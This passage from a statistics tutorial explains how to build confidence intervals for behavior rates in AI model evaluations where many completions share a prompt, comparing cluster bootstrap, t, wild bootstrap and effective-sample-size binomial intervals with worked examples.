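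Software documentation does not always make clear which scheme a function uses. In *Bootcov for two stage bootstrap*, tonitogomez (2010) asked the R mailing list whether `bootcov` resamples only clusters when given a cluster variable. The user wanted the two-stage method from Davison and Hinkley's 1997 textbook. A quick way to test an unfamiliar function is to run it on a data set in which every prompt has the same rate. The standard error will be zero if the function uses the one-stage scheme and nonzero if it uses the two-stage scheme.

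Some studies need to resample at several levels because their data have more than one source of dependence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzes 265,000 answers that 53 "runners" collected from language models for a graduate course. Each runner sampled a model 50 times on each assigned question. The paper estimates the rank correlation between how often a model agrees with itself and whether its majority answer is correct. Its bootstrap resamples runners, then questions within each runner, 2,000 times, and takes percentile intervals. It does not resample the 50 answers, which enter the analysis as one summary per question.

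Because several runners worked on the same questions, Ding also ran a check that resamples questions instead of runners. All 12 correlations stayed above zero under both schemes, but the interval widths sometimes differed greatly. For GPT-4.1 nano on competition mathematics, the correlation is 0.47, with an interval of 0.25 to 0.64 when runners are resampled and 0.38 to 0.54 when questions are. The first interval is more than twice as wide as the second. Each runner had 25 questions per benchmark and condition, so if the formula for averages roughly carries over to correlations, double counting could widen the first interval by at most 40%. The runners wrote their own prompts, so real differences between runners probably explain much of the rest.

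### Percentile, BCa and bootstrap-t intervals

The evaluator can turn the resamples into an interval in several ways. The simplest uses only their standard deviation. MacKinnon and colleagues multiply it by a critical value from the t distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom, which is 2.09 for 20 prompts. The other methods also use the shape of the bootstrap distribution. The approximate 95% intervals for the invented data are as follows.

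| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap standard error with 1.96 | 2 to 22% |
| Bootstrap standard error with 2.09 | 2 to 22% |
| Percentile | 3 to 23% |
| BCa | 5 to 26% |
| Bootstrap-t | 4 to 35% |

The percentile interval can be asymmetric, and it never extends below 0% or above 100%. In the invented data, it extends further above the estimate than below it because a few prompts have very high rates. But the method treats the spread of resampled rates around 12% as the range of plausible true rates. This works well if the distribution is symmetric and its width doesn't depend on the true rate, but neither condition holds here.

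The BCa interval (short for "bias-corrected and accelerated") also takes its ends from the sorted resampled rates, but at adjusted percentiles. For each end, it replaces the usual percentile with

$$\Phi\!\left(z_0+\frac{z_0+z}{1-a(z_0+z)}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z$ is −1.96 for the lower end and 1.96 for the upper. The bias correction $z_0$ is zero if half of the resampled rates lie below the original estimate, and positive if more than half do. The acceleration $a$ measures how quickly the standard error changes as the rate changes. An evaluator estimates it by leaving out one prompt at a time:

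$$a = \frac{\sum_i d_i^3}{6\left(\sum_i d_i^2\right)^{3/2}},$$

where $d_i$ is the average of the leave-one-out rates minus the rate without prompt $i$. If $z_0$ and $a$ are both zero, the result is the percentile interval. In the invented data both are about 0.07, which moves the ends from the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles to the 5.6th and 99.3rd. That raises the interval to between 5% and 26%.

The bootstrap-t interval corrects for error in the standard error itself. In each resample the evaluator computes both the rate $\hat p^*$ and its clustered standard error, and then the ratio

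$$t^* = \frac{\hat p^*-\hat p}{\mathrm{SE}^*}.$$

The percentiles of $t^*$ replace ±1.96, and they trade places, so that the low values of $t^*$ set the upper end:

$$\left[\hat p - t^*_{0.975}\,\mathrm{SE},\;\; \hat p - t^*_{0.025}\,\mathrm{SE}\right].$$

For the invented data, $t^*_{0.025}$ is about −4.6 and $t^*_{0.975}$ is about 1.65. The large negative value comes from resamples with few of the four prompts that have rates of 30% or more. About 1% of resamples contain none of them. Those resamples have very low rates and tiny standard errors, so the original 12% lies many standard errors away. A real set of 20 prompts could have missed the worst prompts in the same way, and the upper end of 35% allows for this.

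MacKinnon and colleagues describe the bootstrap-t as better "at least in theory" than an interval based on the bootstrap standard error. It is also the least stable of these intervals when prompts are few and uneven, because it uses standard errors from resamples that may contain hardly any misbehavior. For linear regressions, which include a plain rate as the simplest case, they prefer the wild cluster bootstrap, which randomly flips the signs of all the residuals in a cluster together. The gap between 22% and 35% is still worth reporting because it shows that the upper limit depends heavily on the method with only 20 such uneven prompts.

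In *evalci*, the function `cluster_ci` resamples whole clusters, but percentile and BCa intervals come from a separate function, `ci`, which treats scores as independent. If every prompt has the same number of completions, an evaluator can get a clustered BCa interval by giving `ci` one rate per prompt, because resampling those rates is equivalent to resampling the prompts with their completions. The library's author tested the bootstrap intervals on 200 synthetic data sets, which is enough to reveal a serious mistake but too few to distinguish 95% coverage reliably from 92%.

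### Statistics without a simple formula

The bootstrap is more useful for quantities other than a plain rate, because the evaluator can recompute almost any statistic in each resample. One example is the share of misbehaving completions that are severe. The number of severe completions and the number of misbehaving completions both depend on which prompts are in the set, and recomputing their ratio in each resample accounts for the correlation between them.

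Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, use the cluster bootstrap for a more complicated ratio. They sampled 100 completions for each of 100 prompts per task and estimated roughly how many plausible choices a model has at each step of a completion. Their measure is the exponential of a ratio, the average total uncertainty of a completion divided by the average length. Each of 2,000 resamples draws 100 prompts and keeps all 100 completions of each. For Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, the measure fell by 50.8% after instruction tuning, with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. An analyst could derive an approximate formula for that standard error, but would need a different formula for the correlations in the same paper.

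Differences between several rates work the same way. *The Organization of Inference* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tests whether a larger token budget helps a coding agent more if it plans before starting work. The estimate, which combines four success rates on 40 tasks, is 15.0 points, with a task-cluster bootstrap interval of 4.2 to 25.8. Treating all 960 runs as independent would give a wider interval, about 2.6 to 27.4. Clustering probably narrows the interval here because a hard task lowers all four success rates, and much of that effect cancels in the comparison.

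Evaluators may also care about the worst prompts. The average rate over the worst quarter of the invented prompts is 45.2%, and the cluster bootstrap can give a rough interval for it. The bootstrap fails for the rate on the worst prompt. The highest rate is 80% in 64% of resamples and lower in the others, so the percentile interval runs from 30% to 80%. No resample can contain a prompt worse than the worst one tested, although the population may well include some.

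Thresholds are another case. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half of the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

METR (2026) builds its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap that draws families of related tasks, then tasks within families, then attempts at each task. It does this separately for each model. When fitting the curve, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. It recomputes these weights in every resample.

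For Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is more than four times the estimate, and a symmetric interval of the same width around the estimate would extend below zero. METR warns that time horizon "is not precise" and that the error bars should be taken seriously, because the result can change depending on which harder tasks are in a resample.

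METR's scheme redraws runs as well as tasks, so it probably counts some of the noise twice. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports around eight runs per task. With that many runs and an ICC of 0.5, redrawing the runs would make the standard error of an average only about 5% too large. Redrawing tasks within families could add more, depending on how similar the families are.

A week after that report, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and found that the new estimates generally fell within the existing intervals. This is encouraging but not a strong test of coverage, because about 155 of the 228 tasks were also in the old suite.

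## What changes when there are few prompts?

The clustered standard error and the cluster bootstrap both use the variation in behavior rates among the tested prompts to estimate the variation across prompts in general. With five prompts, that estimate rests on only five rates, however many completions the evaluator samples. The standard error can then be far from its true value, and the usual multiplier of 1.96 does not account for this.

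### How far off the standard error can be

If every prompt has the same number of completions, the corrections CV1 to CV3 remove the downward bias in the clustered variance estimate. Without them, the estimate would be 5% too small on average with 20 prompts and 20% too small with five. But even the corrected estimate varies a lot from one set of prompts to the next.

If the prompt rates roughly follow a normal distribution, we can calculate how much it varies. With five prompts, one study in ten gets a standard error less than 52% as large as it should be. The corresponding figure is 78% with 20 prompts and 87% with 50. Long-tailed rates make this worse. The standard deviation of the estimated variance, as a fraction of the true variance, is

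$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{G-1}+\frac{\kappa}{G}},$$

where $\kappa$ is the excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and positive for one with long tails. With 20 prompts and normal rates, the formula gives 32%. For a population shaped like the 20 invented rates, $\kappa$ is about 2.6 and the result is 48%.

Skewed rates cause a further problem, because the estimated rate and its standard error then rise and fall together. In a population shaped like the invented data, the correlation between the estimated rate and its estimated variance is about 0.9. (For symmetric rates it would be zero.)

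Suppose the true rate is 12%, but the evaluator happens to write two more harmless prompts instead of the two worst ones. The estimate falls to 5% and the standard error falls from 5.1 to 2.5 points. If the set instead contains two copies of each of the worst prompts and two fewer harmless ones, the estimate rises to 19% and the standard error rises to 6.4 points. Both estimates are off by seven points, but the interval around the high one is wide enough to contain 12%, while the interval around the low one ends near 10%. An interval that misses the true rate is therefore most likely to make a model look safer than it is.

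### The t interval

The simplest remedy replaces 1.96 with a value from Student's t distribution, which allows for the error in the standard error:

$$\hat p \pm t_{G-1}\,\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}.$$

The degrees of freedom are the number of prompts minus one, not the number of completions minus one. For the invented data, the interval runs from 1.3 to 22.7% instead of 2.0 to 22.0%. If the 20 prompts are really four versions each of five requests, the standard error is 6.6 points and $t_4$ is 2.78, so the interval runs from −6 to 30%.

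This t interval has exactly 95% coverage if the observed prompt rates are independent draws from one normal distribution. Economists also justify it for a small number of very large clusters, but MacKinnon and colleagues point out that this justification requires the dependence within a cluster to fade quickly as the cluster grows, and that even the simplest model of a shared cluster effect violates this requirement. Completions of one prompt share the same underlying rate, so the first is as correlated with the hundredth as with the second. For behavior rates, the t interval therefore depends on the prompt rates being close to normally distributed, or on having enough prompts that their average is close to normally distributed.

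A percentile cluster bootstrap does not make this adjustment. If the prompt rates are near normal, the resampled rates are too, and the percentile interval extends about 1.96 unadjusted standard errors to either side. Its width relative to the t interval is therefore about

$$\frac{1.96}{t_{G-1}}\sqrt{\frac{G-1}{G}}.$$

The table also gives the coverage that an interval of this width would have.

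| Prompts | Value of t | Width of percentile interval relative to t interval | Approximate coverage of percentile interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.63 | 85% |
| 8 | 2.36 | 0.78 | 89% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.91 | 93% |
| 50 | 2.01 | 0.97 | 94% |

The standard set of misalignment questions has eight prompts. With that number, the percentile interval would miss the true rate about twice as often as it should, even in this favorable case, and drawing more resamples would not help.

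### Unequal prompts

If some prompts have many more completions than others, using $G-1$ degrees of freedom overstates how precisely the standard error is estimated. Suppose again that four prompts have 10, 10, 10 and 70 completions. The fourth prompt dominates both the pooled rate and its estimated variance, so the effective number of prompts is less than four.

Along with CV2 and CV3, Bell and McCaffrey proposed a way to estimate the degrees of freedom. They used an approximation by the statistician Franklin Satterthwaite, which chooses the t distribution whose degrees of freedom match the variability of the variance estimate $\widehat V$:

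$$\nu = \frac{2\,E[\widehat V]^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\widehat V)}.$$

A precise variance estimate has a small $\mathrm{Var}(\widehat V)$ and so gets many degrees of freedom. Calculating the two moments requires a working model of the data. Bell and McCaffrey assume independent, normal errors with equal variance. For CV2 and a single pooled rate, this gives

$$\nu = \left[\sum_i h_i^2+\sum_{i\ne j}\frac{h_i^2h_j^2}{(1-h_i)(1-h_j)}\right]^{-1},$$

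where $h_i$ is prompt $i$'s share of all completions and the second sum includes each pair of prompts in both orders. If all the shares are equal, $\nu$ is exactly $G-1$. For the four prompts, it is 1.6 instead of 3, which raises the multiplier from 3.2 to 5.6. With the CV2 standard error of 0.20, the interval is 45% plus or minus 113 percentage points, so it excludes no rate at all.

Independent errors are an odd assumption for data that need clustering. Imbens and Kolesár (2016) proposed a version that assumes a common correlation within clusters and estimates it from the residuals. With an ICC of 0.47, the four prompts would have only 1.2 degrees of freedom. Pustejovsky and Tipton (2018) extended the CV2 method to tests of several coefficients at once, and the R package clubSandwich implements their procedures. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, simulations show that these joint tests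 rarely reject too often but are sometimes much too conservative. They recommend CV3 with $G-1$ degrees of freedom, or the wild cluster bootstrap, and use the estimated degrees of freedom mainly as a check. They think this check is most needed when there are about 12 clusters or fewer, or when cluster sizes are very uneven.

A related diagnostic is the effective number of clusters, which Carter, Schnepel and Steigerwald proposed in 2017. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models*, give the general formula. For a pooled behavior rate it simplifies to

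$$G^*(\rho)=\frac{\left(\sum_i\gamma_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\gamma_i^2},\qquad \gamma_i=m_i+\rho\,m_i(m_i-1).$$

Each $\gamma_i$ is proportional to the variance that prompt $i$ contributes to the pooled rate if the ICC is $\rho$. When every prompt has the same number of completions, $G^*$ equals $G$. The four uneven prompts have an effective number of 1.9 at an ICC of zero and 1.1 at an ICC of one. If the rate pools all the answers in Nadaf's misalignment study, its 83 unevenly sampled prompts have an effective number of 23 at an ICC of zero and 9 at an ICC of one.

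A low effective number is a useful warning, but a high one does not rule out problems, because the formula uses only the number of completions per prompt and ignores how the prompts' rates are distributed. The invented data have an effective number of 20, the maximum, although two prompts account for 70% of the estimated variance. Averaging the prompt rates solves the problem of unequal numbers of completions but not that of skewed rates.

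### The wild cluster bootstrap

The wild cluster bootstrap builds an interval by testing candidate rates one at a time. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller proposed the version that most economists use in 2008. For a behavior rate, it works as follows:

1. Choose a hypothesized rate $p_0$ and calculate each prompt's deviation from it, $X_i-m_ip_0$, which is the number of occurrences minus the number expected.
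2. Compute the t statistic, $(\hat p-p_0)/\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}$.
3. Toss a coin for each prompt and flip the sign of its deviation if the coin lands tails.
4. Compute the t statistic again from the altered deviations.
5. Repeat the last two steps many times, or go through every possible pattern of signs. The p-value is the share of patterns whose t statistic is at least as far from zero as the original one.
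6. Repeat the whole procedure for other values of $p_0$. The 95% interval contains every rate with a p-value above 0.05.

The method flips all the completions of a prompt together, so it preserves their correlation. Unlike the ordinary cluster bootstrap, it also keeps every prompt in every resample. MacKinnon and colleagues think this is partly why it is more accurate when clusters differ in size, because each resample has the same cluster sizes as the data.

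The three invented prompts have rates of 0%, 30% and 60%. If we test a hypothesized rate of 10%, their deviations from it are −10, 20 and 50 percentage points.

| Signs flipped | Deviations | Mean deviation | t statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the actual data) | −10, 20, 50 | 20.0 | 1.15 |
| First prompt | 10, 20, 50 | 26.7 | 2.22 |
| Second prompt | −10, −20, 50 | 6.7 | 0.30 |
| First and second prompts | 10, −20, 50 | 13.3 | 0.66 |

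The other four patterns are mirror images of these, with negative t statistics. Four of the eight patterns give t statistics at least as extreme as the one from the data, so the p-value is 0.5 and the confidence interval includes a rate of 10%.

The full invented data have $2^{20}$ patterns, about a million. The resulting 95% interval runs from about 1.5% to 23%, nearly the same as the t interval.

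With very few prompts, there are too few patterns for the test to reject any rate at the 5% level. Five prompts allow only 32 patterns, and the actual data and their mirror image always count as extreme, so the p-value can't be less than 2/32, or 0.0625. For example, take the five requests with average rates of 32, 23.5, 4.5, 0 and 0%. A hypothesized rate of 50% is higher than all of them, but its p-value is 0.0625, so it stays in the interval, as does every other rate up to 100%. With six prompts the smallest possible p-value is 0.031, so six is the minimum for a 95% interval.

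Matthew Webb proposed a way around this in 2014. His method multiplies each deviation by one of six weights chosen at random ($\pm\sqrt{1/2}$, $\pm 1$ or $\pm\sqrt{3/2}$) instead of by 1 or −1. Five prompts then allow $6^5$, or 7,776, combinations. MacKinnon and colleagues report that the six weights work almost as well as sign flips for most numbers of clusters, and sometimes much better when there are very few. The extra combinations make finer p-values possible, but they add no information about how prompts differ.

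The other limitation matters even with 20 prompts. Flipping signs assumes that a deviation above the true rate is as likely as an equal deviation below it, which is impossible for most rare behaviors. Suppose we test a rate of 23% on the invented data. A harmless prompt has a rate of 0%, which is 23 points below the tested rate, so flipping its sign gives it a rate of 46%. Flipping the prompt with a rate of 80% gives it a rate of −34%.

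If the true rate were 23% and most prompts were still harmless, a few prompts would need very high rates. The sign flips do not reproduce prompt sets that miss most of those prompts, but the bootstrap-t interval, whose upper end is 35%, allows for such sets. The t interval and the wild cluster bootstrap both assume symmetry, so their agreement is weak reassurance here. Economists sometimes handle asymmetry by calculating a separate p-value for each tail, but that would change nothing for a plain rate, because every sign pattern has a mirror image.

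The software is fast, so computing time is rarely a reason to avoid the method. It is available as `boottest` in Stata and Julia and as `fwildclusterboot` in R. When there are few clusters, `boottest` by default uses every sign pattern instead of drawing them at random.

### How many prompts are enough?

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb warn in a guide that there is "no magic number" of clusters that makes the ordinary clustered standard error (CV1) trustworthy. In very favorable cases 20 clusters can be enough, while in unfavorable ones 200 can be too few. Economists sometimes use 50 as a threshold. In a later paper, *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023), MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb consider CV1 fairly reliable with about 50 or more clusters if the clusters are similar in size and otherwise balanced.

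In the leverage paper, MacKinnon and colleagues use simulations to show how much balance matters. They created 3,000 regression designs with 20 clusters and 2,000 observations, and another 3,000 with 30 clusters and 3,000 observations. The clusters were very uneven. In the 20-cluster designs, the smallest cluster had 8 to 32 observations and the largest had 229 to 378. For each design, they generated 10,000 data sets and counted how often a test at the 5% level rejected a true hypothesis. A confidence interval based on the same test would miss the true value equally often.

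They then related these rejection rates to how unevenly the clusters influenced the coefficient of interest. In the most even designs, tests with CV1 and $G-1$ degrees of freedom rejected 5.8% of the time with 20 clusters and 5.5% with 30, but the rates rose steeply as the influence became less even. Tests with CV3 rejected 3.3% and 3.9% of the time in the most even designs, and their fitted curves never exceeded 10.5% with 20 clusters or 11.8% with 30. Wild cluster bootstrap tests also performed well in the more even designs, but the rejection rates of most versions were far from 5% in the least even ones. These were regressions with several yes-or-no variables, so the exact figures don't apply to behavior rates, but CV3 probably still performs better than CV1 when completion counts are very uneven.

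Adding clusters can make the error worse. MacKinnon and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which one cluster held half of the observations. As the number of clusters grew to 201, the share of true hypotheses that CV1 tests rejected at the 5% level rose toward 50%.

A similar calculation for a behavior rate suggests why. Suppose one prompt supplies half the completions, its completions are all alike, and hundreds of small prompts supply the rest. Almost all of the error in the pooled rate then comes from the large prompt. But that prompt pulls the pooled rate halfway toward its own rate, so its residuals are half as large as they should be. The clustered standard error is therefore about half the actual error, whatever the error's size, and the t statistic is always close to 2 or −2. Because the critical value is 1.97, whether the test rejects depends on small variations from the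 other prompts.

Clustered standard errors can also be unreliable when clusters are similar in size. The leverage paper reanalyzes an experiment in the Dominican Republic in which new shops opened in some of 72 local markets. Each market had between 20 and 55 stores, so by the usual rules the clusters were numerous and similar enough. The new shops lowered prices by an estimated 1.5% or so. The p-value was 0.046 with CV1, 0.11 with CV3, and about 0.09 with the wild cluster bootstrap. The effective number of clusters was only 34, partly because only 21 markets had no new shops and each of these had a large influence on the comparison.

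For behavior rates, skewness can cause the same problem even when every prompt has the same number of completions. Suppose one prompt in ten always produces the misbehavior and the others never do, so the true rate is 10%. The number of prompts in the set that produce it follows a binomial distribution, so we can calculate the t interval's coverage without simulation.

| Prompts | Coverage of the 95% t interval | Main way of missing the true rate |
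|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87.6% | The set contains no bad prompts |
| 50 | 87.9% | The set contains at most two bad prompts |
| 200 | About 93% | The set contains at most 13 bad prompts |

Going from 20 prompts to 50 hardly improves coverage. With 20 prompts, 12% of sets contain no bad prompt, so the estimate and its standard error are both zero. With 50 prompts this almost never happens, but a set with two bad prompts gives an estimate of 4% and an interval that ends at 9.6%, just short of the true rate. The number of prompts with the behavior is therefore a better indicator of the interval's reliability than the total number of prompts. The invented data have eight prompts with the behavior, but only four of them have a rate of 30% or more.

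### When a few clusters are enormous

An evaluator who samples a fixed number of completions per prompt controls cluster size. In a chat log clustered by user, cluster size depends on how many messages each user sends, and a few users may send far more than the rest. Chiang, Sasaki and Wang (2023), in *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data*, show that the usual methods can then fail even with an unlimited number of clusters.

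If cluster sizes follow a power law, the chance that a cluster has more than $s$ members falls roughly as $s^{-\alpha}$. For example, if each cluster holds one user's messages and $\alpha$ is 1.5, about 2.8 times as many users have more than 1,000 messages as have more than 2,000. When $\alpha$ is below 2, the variance of the cluster sizes is infinite. If completions within a cluster are also correlated, the largest cluster contributes a substantial part of the total error no matter how many clusters the evaluator adds.

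Under these conditions the t statistic does not approach a normal distribution, whichever of the usual clustered standard errors the evaluator uses. In the paper's examples, a nominal 95% interval with the multiplier 1.96 has a coverage of 94.7% if $\alpha$ is 1.75, 91.3% if it is 1.5 and 75% if it is 1.25. The paper also proves that both the ordinary cluster bootstrap and the wild cluster bootstrap are inconsistent, so more data would not correct them.

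The problem may be common in economics. Chiang and colleagues examined 31 articles with clustered standard errors from two leading journals. In 24 of them, a statistical test rejected the conditions for a normal approximation in at least one regression. Those data sets had clusters such as regions and industries, so we can't infer from them how often the problem occurs in evaluations of language models.

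The paper offers two remedies. The first keeps the pooled estimate but replaces ±1.96 with critical values computed from many small subsamples of clusters, and it works if $\alpha$ is above 1. The second weights each observation by one over the size of its cluster, and it also works when $\alpha$ is 1. For a behavior rate, these weights turn the pooled rate into the plain average of the cluster rates.

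In a chat log, that average describes the typical user rather than the typical response. Using at most, say, 20 randomly chosen responses per user has a similar drawback. If the heaviest users also try hardest to provoke the misbehavior, the limit would lower the estimated share of all responses that show it.

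## Can Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals be repaired, and what if the behavior was never seen?

The t interval for the invented data, 1.3 to 22.7%, is symmetric around the estimate, and for rarer behaviors such intervals extend below zero. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson formulas avoid both problems, but they assume independent trials. Health surveys often sample people in clusters, so survey statisticians have long faced the same difficulty. They keep the binomial formulas but replace the actual sample size, here the number of completions, with the effective sample size.

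### Putting the effective sample size into the formulas

The evaluator computes the clustered standard error, then works out how many independent completions would have the same one:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2} = \frac{0.1056}{0.00262} = 40.3.$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ replaces $N$ in the Wilson formula, and $\hat p\,n_{\text{eff}}$ replaces the number of occurrences. The invented data then count as 4.8 occurrences in 40.3 trials, and the Wilson interval runs from 5.2% to 25.4%.

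With few prompts, the standard error is itself uncertain. Korn and Graubard (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, proposed a modified binomial interval for survey data. It shrinks the effective sample size by a squared ratio of t values:

$$n^* = n_{\text{eff}}\left(\frac{t_{N-1}}{t_{G-1}}\right)^2.$$

For the invented data the ratio is 1.962/2.093, which gives $n^* = 35.4$. The Clopper-Pearson formula then takes $x = \hat p\,n^* = 4.25$ occurrences. Its usual definition adds up the probabilities of whole-number counts, but quantiles of the beta distribution give the same limits:

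$$p_L = B_{0.025}(x,\; n^*-x+1), \qquad p_U = B_{0.975}(x+1,\; n^*-x),$$

where $B_q(a,b)$ is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ has probability $q$. This is the Korn-Graubard interval, and here it runs from 3.5 to 27.3%.

Natalie Dean and Marcello Pagano suggested in 2015 replacing the t value in the numerator with 1.96, which makes almost no difference with 1,000 completions. For the Wilson interval, their version is equivalent to keeping $n_{\text{eff}}$ and using 2.09 instead of 1.96 throughout the formula.

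The logit interval takes another route. It builds a t interval for the log-odds of the behavior, then converts the ends back to rates:

$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} \pm t_{G-1}\,\frac{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}}{\hat p(1-\hat p)}.$$

For the invented data, this is $-1.99 \pm 2.09 \times 0.485$, which converts to 4.7 to 27.3%. According to *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples*, this kind of interval is equivalent to the Wilson interval in large samples.

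| Interval for the invented data (95%) | Limits |
|---|---|
| Naive Wilson, 1,000 completions | 10.1 to 14.2% |
| t interval | 1.3 to 22.7% |
| Wilson on the effective sample size | 5.2 to 25.4% |
| The same with the t adjustment | 4.9 to 26.6% |
| Korn-Graubard | 3.5 to 27.3% |
| Logit with a t value | 4.7 to 27.3% |

All four adjusted intervals have higher upper limits than the t interval. This helps because a t interval that misses the true rate usually lies below it. Their upper limits are still well below the bootstrap-t interval's, which was 35%.

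SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure* documents all of these adjusted intervals. By default, the procedure uses the Korn-Graubard adjustment and caps $n^*$ at the actual sample size, which matters if the prompts' rates happen to be more alike than independent sampling would make them. In Python, an evaluator can get the Korn-Graubard limits from SciPy's beta quantile function, but not from its binomial test function, which accepts only whole numbers.

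Since the ICC depends on what the evaluator measures, the effective sample size does too. In an example from *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), 1,000 rows of clustered document data were equivalent to 217 independent observations for estimating the median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. An evaluator who also wants the rate of severe misbehavior therefore has to compute a new value from the severe cases rather than reuse the 40.3.

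### How often the adjusted intervals contain the true rate

*Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* (Franco, Little and colleagues, 2018) compares the normal interval with seven alternatives, all using the effective sample size. The simulated surveys covered many combinations of cluster sizes, strata and true proportions. With clustered data and a simple estimate of the design effect, every interval contained the true proportion too rarely. For the better formulas, the main cause was error in the estimated effective sample size. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior.

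Franco and colleagues assumed that all strata share one ICC and estimated it from the pooled data. In their simulations, this gave better coverage than the adjustments by Korn and Graubard or by Dean and Pagano. An evaluation could do the same if it tested several kinds of misbehavior, each with its own prompts, and their ICCs were plausibly similar. With a single set of equally sampled prompts, there are no strata to pool. On the invented data, their model and the direct calculation both give a design effect of about 25.

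A more recent simulation, in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026), is closer to an AI evaluation. It simulated a text classifier that is right 90% of the time on average but does better on some people's writing than on others', with an ICC of about 0.1. With 20 people and about 30 texts from each, an Agresti-Coull interval (a close relative of Wilson's) using the effective sample size had 93.0% coverage. Adding Dean and Pagano's adjustment raised this to 94.7%. Each setting had 1,000 simulated samples, so these percentages have a standard error of about 0.7 points. The Wilson interval with both adjustments was also approximately accurate.

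Anglin also found that the two-stage bootstrap had 94.7% coverage in that setting, against 91.7% for the one-stage cluster bootstrap. Two errors probably cancelled, which would explain why this result seems to contradict the advice to keep each cluster's completions together. With 20 clusters, a percentile interval is about 9% too narrow, but the two-stage bootstrap counts the within-cluster noise twice, which makes the interval about 11% wider at this ICC and cluster size. In the invented data, double counting would widen the interval by only 1%, so it would not make up for the small number of prompts.

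The evidence has a large gap for rare behaviors. Franco and colleagues excluded every simulated sample whose estimated variance was zero, so their coverage figures omit samples in which nobody had the characteristic.

### The official standard

The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) applies the Korn-Graubard interval to proportions from all its complex surveys. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, chose the Clopper-Pearson form because it performs well with few events and is generally conservative. Their rules use the interval to decide whether the agency should publish an estimate at all:

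- The agency suppresses an estimate if the effective sample size is below 30.
- It also suppresses an estimate if the interval is at least 30 percentage points wide, or if it is between 5 and 30 points wide and its width exceeds 130% of the estimate.
- A statistician reviews any estimate with fewer than eight degrees of freedom, because the estimated variance then has a relative standard error above 50%.

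The invented data would meet the agency's requirements for effective sample size (40) and degrees of freedom (19). But the agency would suppress the 12% estimate from these 1,000 completions of 20 prompts, because the Korn-Graubard interval is about 24 points wide, twice the estimate. The naive interval is four points wide and would have passed. An AI developer need not withhold such a result, since a rough estimate of a dangerous behavior is better than none.

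### Does an effective sample size have to be a whole number?

In a July 2026 preprint, Kaur rejects the Korn-Graubard approach for AI evaluations. In a template for reporting red-team results in which no harm occurred, Kaur asks for a bound adjusted for clustering, from either a beta-binomial model or generalized estimating equations (GEE, a regression method for correlated data). Kaur specifically rules out Clopper-Pearson on an effective sample size, because the Clopper-Pearson interval is defined for a whole number of independent trials and an effective sample size is usually not a whole number.

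The interval can be calculated from fractional counts because the beta distribution accepts any positive parameters. In the survey literature, Franco and colleagues state that non-integer values are permissible in such calculations. The results are also consistent with those for nearby whole numbers. The invented data count as 4.25 occurrences in 35.4 trials, and their interval of 3.5 to 27.3% lies between those for 4 in 35 (3.2 to 26.7%) and 5 in 36 (4.7 to 29.5%).

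Kaur's stronger objection is that the design effect only matches variances. Two distributions can have the same variance but different tails, and Clopper-Pearson's guarantee of at least 95% coverage depends on the exact binomial tails. *The Exceedance Design Effect* likewise warns that an effective sample size is not an exact replacement for the sample size in a coverage guarantee. A Korn-Graubard interval therefore lacks that guarantee and shouldn't be called "exact".

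Survey statisticians do not rely on that guarantee. They treat the binomial distribution as a working model and judge the interval by its coverage in simulations, where the Korn-Graubard interval is a reasonable approximation but, like its competitors, tends to undercover in clustered samples. Kaur's alternatives are approximations too. A beta-binomial model assumes a particular shape for the differences between prompts, and the usual GEE standard errors need many clusters. The objection is therefore right that the interval lacks the guarantee, but this is not a reason to prefer those methods without comparing their coverage.

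### When a paper reports only totals

To compute the effective sample size, a reader needs the rate for each prompt or a published ICC. Many papers give only the overall rate, the number of prompts and the number of completions. In that case, the reader can use the number of prompts as the sample size in the Wilson formula. For the invented data, a rate of 12% and a sample size of 20 give an interval of 3.7% to 32.5%.

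This treats the study as if the evaluator had kept only one of the 50 completions for each prompt. One completion from each of 20 independently drawn prompts gives 20 independent trials with probability $p$. Averaging all 50 completions per prompt is at least as precise, because a prompt's observed rate lies between 0 and 1 and has mean $p$, so its variance is at most $p(1-p)$. The variance reaches this maximum only when the ICC is 1, which the fallback assumes.

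This loses more precision when the real ICC is lower. With the invented data's ICC of 0.47, the effective sample size is about twice the number of prompts. With an ICC of 0.05, it would be about 290, and the fallback interval would be nearly four times as wide as necessary.

The fallback is conservative about the variance, but it does not guarantee 95% coverage, because the Wilson interval's coverage can fall below the nominal level even with independent trials. It also assumes that the prompts are independent. If 20 prompts come from five templates, the number to use is five. The fallback can also fail for a pooled rate when the number of completions varies widely across prompts. If four prompts have 10, 10, 10 and 70 completions, an ICC of 1 would give an effective sample size of just under two, not four.

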